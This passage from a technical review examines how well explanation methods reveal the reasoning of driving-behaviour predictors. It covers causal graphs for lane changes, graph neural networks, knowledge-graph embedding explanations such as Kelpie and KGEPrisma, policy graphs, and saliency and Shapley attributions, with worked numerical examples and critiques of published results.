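The effect sizes also depend on the balanced data, in which two-thirds of the frames precede a lane change. If a critical TTC raised the probability of a lane change from 0.40 to 0.85 in such data, the same evidence would raise it from about 0.003 to 0.028 on a road where only 1% of frames precede a lane change, so the effect would shrink from 0.45 to less than 0.03.

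The forecasts themselves are good. The table gives macro F1 scores in percent. For the last two columns, the group trained new models and counted back from the moment before the car began moving sideways.

| Seconds before the event | Before reaching the lane marking | Before sideways motion | Before sideways motion, without sideways speed and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 96.3 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
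| 1–2 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| 2–3 | 95.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| 3–4 | 89.3 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| 4–5 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 76.9 |

Three to four seconds ahead, the score is between those of LC-LLM and the group's 12-feature graph predictor. The middle column may be more impressive, since random guessing would score about 33. Its scores also barely change with time, and at seven to eight seconds ahead the score is still 71.6. Some of this success probably comes from facts that stay the same for several seconds, such as the lane, since a car in the leftmost lane can't move left.

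The last column is meant to support the causal analysis. Before sideways motion began, the estimated effects of sideways speed and acceleration were only 0.07 to 0.09, and removing both variables made little difference to the scores. But almost any method would pass this test, because a car's sideways speed is nearly always close to zero before it starts to move sideways, and so is of little use for predicting what comes next.

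### What it would mean to set TTC alone

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 36 metres behind another and closing at 3 m/s has a TTC of 12 seconds. One could lower it to 3 seconds by either cutting the gap to 9 metres or raising the closing speed to 12 m/s. In the first case the driver is tailgating and could ease off slightly, while in the second the driver has to brake hard or change lane soon. Drivers would probably react differently in the two cases, so a TTC of 3 seconds has no single effect.

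Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*, discuss this problem for body mass index, which combines weight and height. Many combinations give the same index, so readers can't tell from an effect of the index whether weight or height was responsible. They recommend drawing both the calculated variable and its components in the graph, then explicitly choosing which to study.

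The gap and the relative speed together determine the TTC, so with exact measurements it is impossible to study TTC while keeping both constant. It is possible here only because the categories are coarse. Suppose "close" covers gaps of 20 to 40 metres and "much faster" covers closing speeds of 5 to 10 m/s. Cars that are both close and much faster then have TTCs between 2 and 8 seconds, some critical and some not. Any "effect of TTC" among these cars comes from differences in gap and speed that the categories hide, and moving the cut-offs would change that effect.

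The measured effect of 0.451 compares cars that are rapidly catching up with the car ahead to cars that are falling behind it. A car cannot go from one state to the other without changing its relative speed, so the number makes sense as a comparison of two traffic situations, but not as the effect of TTC by itself.

Relative speed is one speed minus another, and TTC is calculated from relative speed and the gap. In the recorded left change, the links from the car's speed to its relative speed and from relative speed to TTC are therefore arithmetic and would hold for any driver. The other two links, from the speed limit to the car's speed and from TTC to the manoeuvre, concern what drivers do. Berrie and colleagues call the association between a variable and its own component "tautological", and people easily mistake such an association for a discovery even though it is correct.

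Calculated variables can also mislead the search for arrows. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which X completely determines Y, and Y affects Z. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so a standard method called the PC algorithm wrongly removes the arrow from Y to Z. DECI works differently but faces the same basic difficulty, because exact data would look the same whether a manoeuvre depends on TTC or on the gap and relative speed in the same combination.

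Interventions on a driver's actions are easier to interpret. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) takes recorded highD scenes and changes one vehicle's actions so that it collides with another. Similarly, one could ask whether a driver would still have moved left if the car ahead had been going 5 m/s faster. The new gap, relative speed and TTC would all follow from that one change.

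### Drivers in a hurry

highD does not record what drivers want. Someone in a hurry drives faster, which shortens the TTC, and may also change lane more often whatever the TTC is. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 drivers are in a hurry. Half of them have a critical TTC, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Of the hurried drivers, 67% change left, and of the others 13% do, and TTC makes no difference to either group.

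In total, 134 + 104 = 238 drivers (24%) change left. Of the 180 with a critical TTC, 67 + 10 = 77 (43%) do. These percentages match the probabilities in the group's illustration, but in this example TTC has no effect. In a model without a variable for hurry, the whole difference would appear to be an effect of TTC.

All three refutation tests would miss the mistake. Replacing TTC with random values would show no effect, as it should. Adding a random variable would change nothing, because that variable is unrelated to hurry. Repeating the analysis on a random 80% of the drivers would give roughly the same 24% and 43%. The tests can expose programming errors, false effects estimated from noise, and results that depend on a few cases, though the last was unlikely with 450,000 frames.

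Manzour and colleagues' second test adds what they describe as a simulated common cause. According to Sharma and Kiciman (2020), the variable that *DoWhy* adds is independent of the rest of the data, so the test doesn't check for hidden confounders. Another *DoWhy* test adds a variable correlated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, and measures how much the estimate changes. That test would show how strong a hidden factor such as hurry would have to be to explain away the estimate of 0.451, but Manzour and colleagues don't report it.

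Zhang and colleagues point out that drones filming a motorway also don't record the tail lights of the car in front, although drivers respond to them. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (2020) leaves out indicator lights in its highD experiment because the true values aren't available. A driver may signal early and move right to reach an exit, a reason that appears nowhere in the 47 variables, but the software will still produce a chain of causes from those variables.

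### The driver or the model

An engineer investigating a bad forecast needs an explanation of the model, as does the refused loan applicant in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). A traffic researcher wants to learn about drivers, but *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that changing a model's input does not generally reveal real-world causes.

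The chains are weak evidence about drivers because they leave out hurry, exits and other relevant facts. Manzour and colleagues don't claim otherwise, despite their paper's title. They call the manoeuvre's parents "candidate" direct contributors and state that passing the refutation tests doesn't prove a causal effect. They also plan to add richer temporal relations. Each sample currently describes a single moment, so the model has no information about how long a driver has been stuck behind a lorry.

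The chains are better as descriptions of the model, but they are still incomplete. When the model makes a forecast, the states of all 47 variables are already known. Since no arrows lead out of the manoeuvre, its probability depends only on its parents. If the TTC is known to be critical, deleting the arrow from relative speed to TTC would not change the forecast. That arrow describes how the model would explain the critical TTC. Relative speed can affect the forecast only if it has its own arrow to the manoeuvre.

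Even the final link doesn't measure how much TTC contributed to this forecast. The lift is computed by setting TTC to critical and averaging over the whole range of traffic in the model, so two cars with a critical TTC get the same lift, even if one has an empty lane on its left and the other is boxed in. A what-if test on each car could show the difference.

To learn what drivers do, researchers would need an experiment. They could put people in a driving simulator, have the car ahead slow down at random moments, and count how many change lanes. The random timing would make hurried drivers no more likely than others to meet a slow car, so any difference in lane changes would be due to the car ahead.

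## Neural networks that read graphs, and graphs built to explain them

The last step in the Alcalá graph predictors is arithmetic that a person can check. Other driving systems pass the graph to a neural network, so a person can read the input, but the forecast is about as hard to explain as one made from video. Luettin and colleagues argue in their survey that knowledge graphs can address several weaknesses of deep learning, including the difficulty of understanding what a network has learned. But they also describe graph neural networks, a common way to learn from such graphs, as an extension of deep networks, so using them can easily bring that difficulty back.

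### One step of message passing

A graph neural network gives every node a vector, then updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. This is message passing. Suppose the pedestrian at the curb has a friend who has already stepped into the road, and a car is approaching. In this invented example each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 if the road user is moving, and the second is 1 if they are in the road:

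- pedestrian (1, 0)
- friend (1, 1)
- car (1, 1)

The friend and the car have the same vector, but the network learns different weights for different relations. Suppose it multiplies vectors by 0.8 along WALKS_WITH and by −0.5 along APPROACHED_BY, then adds the results to the pedestrian's own vector:

(1, 0) + (0.8, 0.8) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (1.3, 0.3)

The network replaces any negative number with zero, though there are none here. Its last layer turns a vector (x, y) into a probability of crossing, σ(x + 2y − 1), where σ is the sigmoid function. Here the probability is σ(0.9), or 0.71. Without the friend, the sum would be (0.5, −0.5), which the network would change to (0.5, 0), and the probability would be 0.38.

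The network has used a fact that the Alcalá ontologies can't represent, and it could handle four friends as easily as one. But the numbers in the pedestrian's vector no longer have their original meaning. The second number used to show whether the pedestrian was in the road. It is now 0.3, a mixture of three road users' positions. Another step would mix in the neighbours of the friend and the car. Real networks take several of these steps, with much longer vectors and with matrices in place of 0.8 and −0.5.

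An engineer can still test a what-if question, for example by deleting the friend from the graph, running the network again and finding that the probability fell from 0.71 to 0.38. This result is easier to understand than the effect of changing some pixels, but it comes from a separate procedure rather than from reading the network.

### CoSI and SemanticFormer

An early driving example is CoSI (Context and Situation Intelligence), from 2021. It combines information about the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings in a knowledge graph, and uses logical rules to infer further facts. A graph neural network then classifies the driving situation. On simulated drives with many driving styles and vehicle types, the network was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 75% for methods that used ordinary feature vectors.

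This suggests that links between things in a scene can carry information that a plain list of features loses. The evidence comes only from simulated traffic and concerns only accuracy. A classifier could gain those 20 points without becoming any easier to explain.

Later work moved on to predicting trajectories. Mlodzian and colleagues released nSKG in a format ready for graph neural networks, and four members of that team then built *SemanticFormer* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It extracts "semantic meta-paths" from a knowledge graph of the scene and uses them to predict several possible trajectories. A meta-path is a sequence of relation types, for example from a car to its piece of lane and then to a neighbouring piece. *SocialFormer* (2024) applies a graph transformer, a related kind of network, to interactions between road users.

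An engineer can read a meta-path and check it against the map. Doing so shows which routes the network had as input, but not why its output favored one of them.

### What an attention weight shows

Many graph neural networks use attention, as transformers do. For each node, the network calculates a weight for every incoming message, then averages the messages using these weights, which add up to 1. The weights can look like an explanation, for instance that the network "paid 90% of its attention to the car".

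Suppose the weights are 0.9 for the car and 0.1 for the friend. At full weight, the car's message would lower the crossing score by 0.2 and the friend's would raise it by 3. The car then contributes 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 and the friend contributes 0.1 × 3 = +0.30. The friend has the larger effect with a ninth of the weight, and the opposite signs of the two effects can't be seen from the weights.

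Different weights can also produce the same forecast. If two friends send identical messages, splitting attention between them 50–50 gives the same forecast as splitting it 90–10. After the first step, a friend's vector may already contain information about the car, so a high weight on that friend could partly reflect the car's influence.

Attention weights are faithful in a narrow sense, because they are the actual proportions in which the network mixed the messages at one step. To find out whether the friend mattered, an engineer has to delete the link and recompute the forecast. The size of the change may not match the deleted link's weight, because the remaining weights rise until they add up to 1 again.

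### Finding the facts behind an embedding's prediction

Embedding models such as TransE and ComplEx need explanations too. Many post-hoc methods score the parts of the input by importance, but the input here is three vectors. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that such a method would only identify important coordinates, which people can't interpret. Researchers therefore look for the facts in the graph that support a predicted link.

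**CrossE** is an embedding model with its own search for such facts. Zhang, Paudel and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate it with the prediction that the First World War involved the German Empire. The search has four steps:

1. Find the relations whose vectors are most similar to that of the predicted relation.
2. Starting with one of these, look for paths of one or two links between the two entities. One path runs from the war to its commander Erich Ludendorff, and from there to the German Empire.
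3. Find entities similar to the First World War, such as the Falklands War.
4. Check whether they have the same pattern. The graph links the Falklands War to Margaret Thatcher as a commander, links Thatcher to the United Kingdom, and records that the war involved the United Kingdom.

The Falklands case counts as one "support" for the explanation, and a path needs at least one. On FB15k, a dataset of general facts, the search found explanations for 26% to 43% of test triples, depending on which of three embedding models supplied the vectors. The average number of supports ranged from 5 to 566, and CrossE's own vectors produced by far the highest average.

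These figures measure how often the search finds a pattern and how common the pattern is. They don't measure faithfulness, because the test never removes a path to see whether the prediction changes. Rossi and colleagues similarly object that the explanations come from the layout of the dataset and that the model only helps to narrow the search.

**Kelpie**, Rossi and colleagues' method, tests the model directly to find two kinds of explanation. A *necessary* explanation is the smallest set of facts about an entity whose removal from the training data would change the model's answer. A *sufficient* explanation is the smallest set that, if added to other entities, would lead the model to give the same answer for them. If a model predicts that Barack Obama is American, removing the fact that he was president of the USA may not change the prediction, because his membership of Congress also supports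 it. The necessary explanation would then include both facts, though the presidency alone might be a sufficient one.

Retraining the whole model for each candidate set would take far too long. Kelpie instead adds a copy of the entity, called a mimic, and trains only the copy's vector while everything else stays fixed. It trains one mimic on all the entity's facts and another without the candidate facts, then compares how high the predicted answer ranks for each. It limits the search to the 20 facts closest to the answer in the graph and combinations of up to four of them. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) note that this kind of filtering has its own problems.

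For the final test, Rossi and colleagues took 100 correct predictions for each model and dataset, removed the facts in the necessary explanations and retrained the model in full. Across five datasets, TransE then got between 49% and 92% of the predictions wrong, and ComplEx between 59% and 98%. Sufficient explanations worked less evenly, as adding their facts to other entities produced the intended answer in 38% to 95% of cases for ComplEx but only 5% to 32% for TransE. Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, independently reran a selection of the experiments, the main set of which would have taken more than four months, and got similar results.

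Some of Kelpie's explanations exposed poor reasoning in models that had predicted people's birthplaces correctly. The sufficient explanation was that the person played for a certain football club, and adding that fact to other people changed their predicted birthplaces too. Such explanations are valuable to an engineer because they are both implausible and faithful.

**KGEPrisma** looks for rules. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *From Latent to Lucid*, assume that a model treats triples with similar vectors in similar ways. To explain a predicted triple, their program proceeds as follows:

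1. It finds the training triples with the closest vectors, 40 in their tests.
2. It keeps the pairs of entities that have the predicted relation, and creates false pairs by swapping in random entities.
3. It lists the patterns of links around each pair and counts how often each occurs.
4. It fits a simple model to find the patterns that best separate true pairs from false ones.
5. It presents these patterns as a rule, as facts about the predicted pair, or as an analogy with a similar pair.

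For the prediction that Alice knows Bob, the rule might be that people know the colleagues of people they know. The supporting facts would be that Alice knows Tom and Tom works with Bob.

Wehner and colleagues also removed the facts in each explanation and retrained, but they added two controls. In one, they removed nothing before retraining, and in the other, they removed random facts near the prediction. The table gives the share of 30 originally correct TransE predictions that were still correct after retraining, averaged over ten runs. A lower share means a more faithful explanation.

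| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random nearby facts | Kelpie | KGEPrisma, best of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| WN18RR (links between words) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Kinship (family ties) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Retraining alone lost about a quarter of the correct answers on Kinship and a fifth on WN18RR. The main results for Kelpie had no such control, so they probably overstate the effect of removing the right facts.

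On FB15k-237 neither method did meaningfully better than chance. Wehner and colleagues found that the predictions TransE got right were mostly links from an entity to itself, which it could memorise without using any neighbouring facts. Rossi and colleagues had made TransE fail on 54% of their sample from the same dataset, so the outcome depends heavily on which predictions one picks and how one trains the model. KGEPrisma did much better with DistMult, a simpler relative of ComplEx. The retrained model got none of the FB15k-237 predictions right with any of KGEPrisma's three versions, compared with 27% for Kelpie. KGEPrisma was also 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie on Kinship.

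*LinkLogic* (2024) introduces a benchmark based on family structures, which offers another way to test explanations besides removing facts. It notes that researchers had mostly judged such explanations by anecdote or through slow user studies.

### Would these methods work on driving graphs?

None of the three papers tests its method on driving data, and the Alcalá graphs would cause difficulties. The lane-change forecast scores triples such as (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC), which links high risk from the car ahead to a left lane change. CrossE's search could find a path between the two through any vehicle that had both. But it also requires an entity similar to highRiskPreceding, with the same path and its own INTENTION_IS triple. Only vehicles have such triples, and no vehicle has the incoming TTC link that starts the path, so the search would find no support and return no explanation.

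Another reason Kelpie would struggle with (NearFromCurb, ACTION, crossRoad) is that the facts about NearFromCurb are the thousands of recorded moments when somebody was near the curb, and deleting four of them would change almost nothing. A noticeable change would require removing whole groups, such as everyone who was near the curb and crossed. KGEPrisma slows down when nodes have many links, as NearFromCurb does.

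Kelpie's mimics could be more useful for a different kind of forecast, in which the software gives a newly observed pedestrian a vector by training it on the five facts while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The software could then score (pedestrian, ACTION, crossRoad) without the generic node or Bayes' rule. Five facts have only 31 non-empty combinations, so an engineer could remove each combination in turn and list those that change the forecast. This might be too slow for a moving car but would suit an investigation. The explanations would apply to the new predictor, not the published one.

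### A graph built by watching a driver

A graph can also explain the behavior of a driver that doesn't use one. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built such a graph from 830 nuScenes drives of about 20 seconds each. Their method needs only a record of what the recording car did and what was around it, so it would work for a human driver or any driving software.

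They describe each half-second with 11 features, including the car's speed range, its position in the lane, and whether there is a crosswalk or a pedestrian ahead. Each combination of values is a state, and each state the car visited becomes a node. An edge represents an action, such as braking or turning left, and records how often that action led from one state to another. The features allow 122,880 states, but the drives contain only about 33,000 frames, so most states never occur and many others must be rare.

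The group then defines "desires" by hand. The desire to let a pedestrian cross applies when the car is moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian in front, and the car fulfils it by braking or stopping. The intention value of a state is the probability that a car starting in that state will fulfil the desire. If the value is at least 0.5, the program attributes the intention to the car.

Suppose a car is driving slowly towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead. In 80% of such moments it brakes, and in the rest it drives on and misses the opportunity to let the pedestrian cross, so the intention value is 0.8. If an earlier state with no pedestrian visible leads to this one 60% of the time, and otherwise to no such opportunity, its value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is too low for the program to attribute the intention. At 70% the value would be 0.56, and the program would attribute an intention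 to let a pedestrian cross before anyone had appeared. The value therefore depends on how often pedestrians appear as well as on how the car behaves.

In the nuScenes drives, the program attributes this intention to the car 1.0% of the time, or in roughly 330 frames (under three minutes of driving). The car fulfils it in 83.6% of those cases. Montese and colleagues suggest that in the rest, the car may have steered around pedestrians, ignored people who were not in its lane, or passed police officers directing traffic.

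The fulfilment rate of 84% counts only states that pass the threshold of 0.5, so it is not the share of pedestrians the car gives way to at crosswalks. For example, if two states each occur 100 times, the car might brake 84 times in one and 20 times in the other. Only the first state passes the threshold, so the fulfilment rate is 84%, although the car braked in 52% of all cases. Because of the threshold, the rate is at least 50% however the driver behaves. It was also calculated from the drives used to build the graph, not tested on new ones.

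The paper's text gives the same figure, 83.6%, for crosswalks, stop signs and traffic lights, but a separate table confirms it only for stop signs in daylight. The figures for crosswalks and traffic lights may be copying errors.

If the figure is right, then in situations where the recorded car usually went on to brake near a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, it did so about five times in six. The figure doesn't show whether the car braked for the pedestrian, since braking for a red light at the same crosswalk would also count.

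The definitions of undesirable behaviour need similar care. The program attributes an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, with a fulfilment rate of 90.2%. But any action near the sign other than braking or stopping counts as ignoring it, including half a second of coasting before the driver brakes.

The program can give the wrong purpose for an action. In one scene, another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the recording car braked. When asked why it would brake, the program returned a lane change to the left as the purpose, with a 20% chance that braking would raise that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues acknowledge that the car was probably avoiding a collision, which was not on their list of desires. The program can choose only from that list, though readers can at least see from the tiny numbers that the answer is weak.

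The graph was more successful at exposing faults in the data. In the same scene, the intention to change lane appeared later than the manoeuvre, and the group traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the nuScenes map. They also found no intentions related to stop signs at night, possibly because the night drives took place in areas without them.

### Graph-based and post-hoc are separate properties

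A policy graph is both a graph and a post-hoc explanation, while some faithful explanations involve no graph at all. All four combinations exist:

| | Explanation from the forecast's own calculation | Explanation computed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast made from a graph** | Alcalá terms, one per fact | Kelpie or KGEPrisma applied to an embedding |
| **Forecast or action made without a graph** | fuzzy rules used alone | policy graph, saliency map |

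The difference matters most when someone asks what would have changed the outcome. An engineer can change a fact in the Alcalá predictor and see how the forecast itself changes. A policy graph only predicts what the driver would do in an altered scene, so the engineer would have to put the actual driver or driving software in that scene to check the prediction.

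## Saliency maps and feature attribution in driving

Most crossing predictors are neural networks with no readable facts inside, so engineers usually have to start from the inputs to explain a forecast. Feature attribution scores each input's importance to one output. If the inputs are pixels, the scores form a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare the input with. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

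### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Let S be a network's score for "will cross" and xᵢ the brightness of one pixel. The input gradient is

∂S / ∂xᵢ

Computing the gradient of a network's score with respect to a pixel requires access to the network's weights and one backward pass. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, which can differ greatly from what the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a score equals an input x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though removing the input would lower the score from 1 to 0.

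Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise. The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a value of zero, so the method can't show that a pedestrian's black coat contributed to the score. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) adapts integrated gradients to a network that predicts the paths of vehicles.

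Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, a coarse grid in which each channel responds to some visual pattern. If Aₖ is channel k's grid of activations, then

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over the grid

map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

This requires access to the layer as well as the gradients. A high value means that patterns which raise the score are active in that part of the image. Many networks reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, an area that may be much larger than a distant pedestrian's head.

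In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) consider gradient maps of this kind suitable for simple tasks with a single input, such as image classification. Models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross often combine image crops with the pedestrian's position, their pose and the car's speed, and a heat map drawn on the image can't show how much the speed contributed to the prediction.

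### Hiding parts of the image

RISE needs no access to the network's insides. It covers random parts of the image many times and records the score each time. D-RISE adapts this to object detectors, which output boxes with a confidence for each. Its response is

f(x) = the highest value of IoU × confidence among the detected people

IoU measures how well a new box matches the original one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the detector still finds the pedestrian in a partly covered image, with a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.8, the response is 0.4. After N random masks, each pixel gets the value

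1/(Np) × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

Mask Mᵢ is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and p is the probability that a spot is visible. A pixel's value is therefore roughly the average response over the masks that leave it visible. A pixel with no effect gets the average over all masks rather than zero, so only differences between pixels in the same map are informative. Each explanation requires running the detector thousands of times.

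### Shapley values for named inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are inputs, such as the car's speed or a neighbouring vehicle:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the network receives only the inputs in S. The fraction weights each term so that φᵢ is the average change in output from adding input i, over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

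Suppose a model estimates the probability that a pedestrian will cross as 0.4 with no information, 0.6 with only the pedestrian's position, 0.5 with only the car's speed, and 0.9 with both. Position adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Speed adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.5.

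With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so researchers usually sample random orders. They also have to choose what to substitute when they leave out the speed, because a trained network normally needs some value there. Substituting an average speed can create a contradiction, such as a slow car with a pedestrian who is rapidly getting larger in the image. Researchers can instead average over the speeds that occur with such images. Sarpong and Commey note that these two choices agree only when the inputs are independent, and that a car's speed and its view of a pedestrian are related.

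### What crossing predictors rely on

Azarmi and colleagues used a simpler method, permutation importance, on five neural networks that predict whether pedestrians in the PIE dataset will cross. They shuffled the values of one input across the test cases and measured how much the accuracy fell. They also shuffled within each of 16 contexts, such as red lights or crossings away from junctions, to avoid mixing very different scenes. Each network received half a second of data and predicted crossing half a second after the driver and pedestrian attended to each other.

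The pedestrian's bounding box, which gives their position and size in the image, contributed most to accuracy, adding 9.1 percentage points on average. The car's speed added 5.1 points, the image around the pedestrian 4.7 and the body pose 1.3. The order was much the same for all five networks.

Posture may still be relevant to crossing despite the low figure for pose. Azarmi and colleagues point out that pose estimates are often wrong for distant or partly hidden people. The image crop also shows posture, so a network may recover some of the information lost when pose is shuffled.

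More worryingly, a model that received only the car's speed had an F1 of 0.74, higher than the published scores Azarmi and colleagues list for three of the five networks (0.64, 0.69 and 0.71). People drove the cars in PIE and presumably slowed for pedestrians who were about to cross, so the speed partly reflects a human driver's forecast. An automated car with such a predictor could treat its own braking as evidence that someone will cross.

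The networks did badly when this cue was misleading. In 17 test cases the pedestrian crossed even though the car was accelerating. The best network predicted 7 of these crossings and the two worst predicted 2 each. Azarmi and colleagues then replaced speed with the rate at which the distance to the pedestrian changes. This made three of the networks less sensitive to swapped values but no more accurate.

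Another way to measure importance is to remove a group of inputs and retrain the network. In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this on PSI with a network whose inputs have readable names.

| Inputs removed | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gaze, head direction, hesitation | 0.88 | 0.86 |
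| Position relative to curb, crosswalk and car | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Traffic situation | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Products of the other inputs | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Ashayer and colleagues conclude that the situation matters most, but that group of inputs also contains a numerical summary of text, and PSI's text includes the human observers' written reasons. Much of the drop from 0.90 to 0.75 may come from losing those human judgements, which a car on the road wouldn't have. A test that removed only the text would settle this. The network's attention weights were about 0.25 for each of the four groups, which gave little indication that one group mattered more than the others.

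Retraining without gaze also measures something different from shuffling. The small drop in performance shows that a new network can do almost as well with other inputs, but the original network may still have relied on gaze.

### Whether the other road users matter

Trajectory predictors take in the movements of surrounding road users on the assumption that people react to each other. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used a variant of Shapley values to test whether predictors use these interactions, and found that existing ones trained on popular datasets did not. The same methods did use interactions on SportVU, a dataset of sports players, where interactions play a larger role.

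Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) examined newer networks on nuScenes and Waymo data in *Super Agents and Confounders*. They calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour's effect on the forecast error, which is possible only once the true path is known. They then reran the networks with no neighbours and with only the helpful ones. The table gives the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of several predicted paths.

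| Network and data | All neighbours | No neighbours | Only helpful neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| BeTop, Waymo | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |

Information about neighbours reduced QEANet's error by about 6 centimetres, and the helpful neighbours alone would have reduced it by about 16. Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours mislead the networks. The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked the helpful neighbours after seeing which ones improved the forecast. Even if each neighbour shifted the forecast at random, keeping those that happened to shift it the right way would lower the error. For MTR and EDA, keeping only the helpful neighbours gained less than a centimetre,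 so misleading neighbours don't seem to be a serious problem for every network.

Their test of retrained copies matters more for anyone who uses attributions as explanations. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each copy gave consistent results from run to run about which neighbours helped, but the copies differed from one another roughly as much as random labels would. A statement such as "the van on the left improved this forecast" can therefore be true of one copy and false of another with similar accuracy, so an investigator needs the exact network that was in the car.

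The attributions also matched human judgement poorly. Neighbours whom people had labelled relevant to the driver were only slightly more likely than others to improve MTR's forecasts. Yet removing all the relevant neighbours changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for removing the others. MTR's forecasts were therefore more sensitive to the relevant neighbours, but including them often did not make the forecasts more accurate.

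### Randomising the network

A convincing outline of a pedestrian in a saliency map may not reflect anything the network has learned, because the outline is already in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised the labels, then compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

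Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no neural network. After several layers were randomized, the integrated gradients map no longer matched the original pattern of positive and negative values, but it still visibly showed a bird, so an engineer judging it by eye could easily have trusted it.

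Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise can score extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave it unhighlighted both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues advise against ranking methods by this test alone. The test is still a good way to detect a map that does not depend on the network.

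The choice of detector may also matter for driving. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four gradient methods to three detectors and scored how much the maps changed when the detectors' weights were randomized. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the other two. They judged the maps by eye on only 15 detections, so the exact scores mean little, but a method that passes on one detector needs to be tested again on another.

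### Deleting the important pixels

The deletion test checks a map against the network's output. A program removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the output f each time. As Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define it, the score is an average over the removed shares q:

deletion score = (1/|Q|) Σ f(image without its top q of pixels)

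A low score is good. If the output goes 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0, the score is 0.3. If it goes 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, the score is 0.65, and the map has probably missed the important pixels. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top pixels first, so a high score is good.

"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value, often black. Blacking out a pedestrian's head creates an image unlike those the network was trained on. The network's output may then drop because the image is unusual, even if the head was not evidence for the original forecast. Blurring looks more natural but leaves some of the information in place.

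Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the values used to replace deleted pixels strongly affected which method had the best deletion score. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images natural. Rankings by insertion score were more stable, but most of that score came from images unlike the networks' training data.

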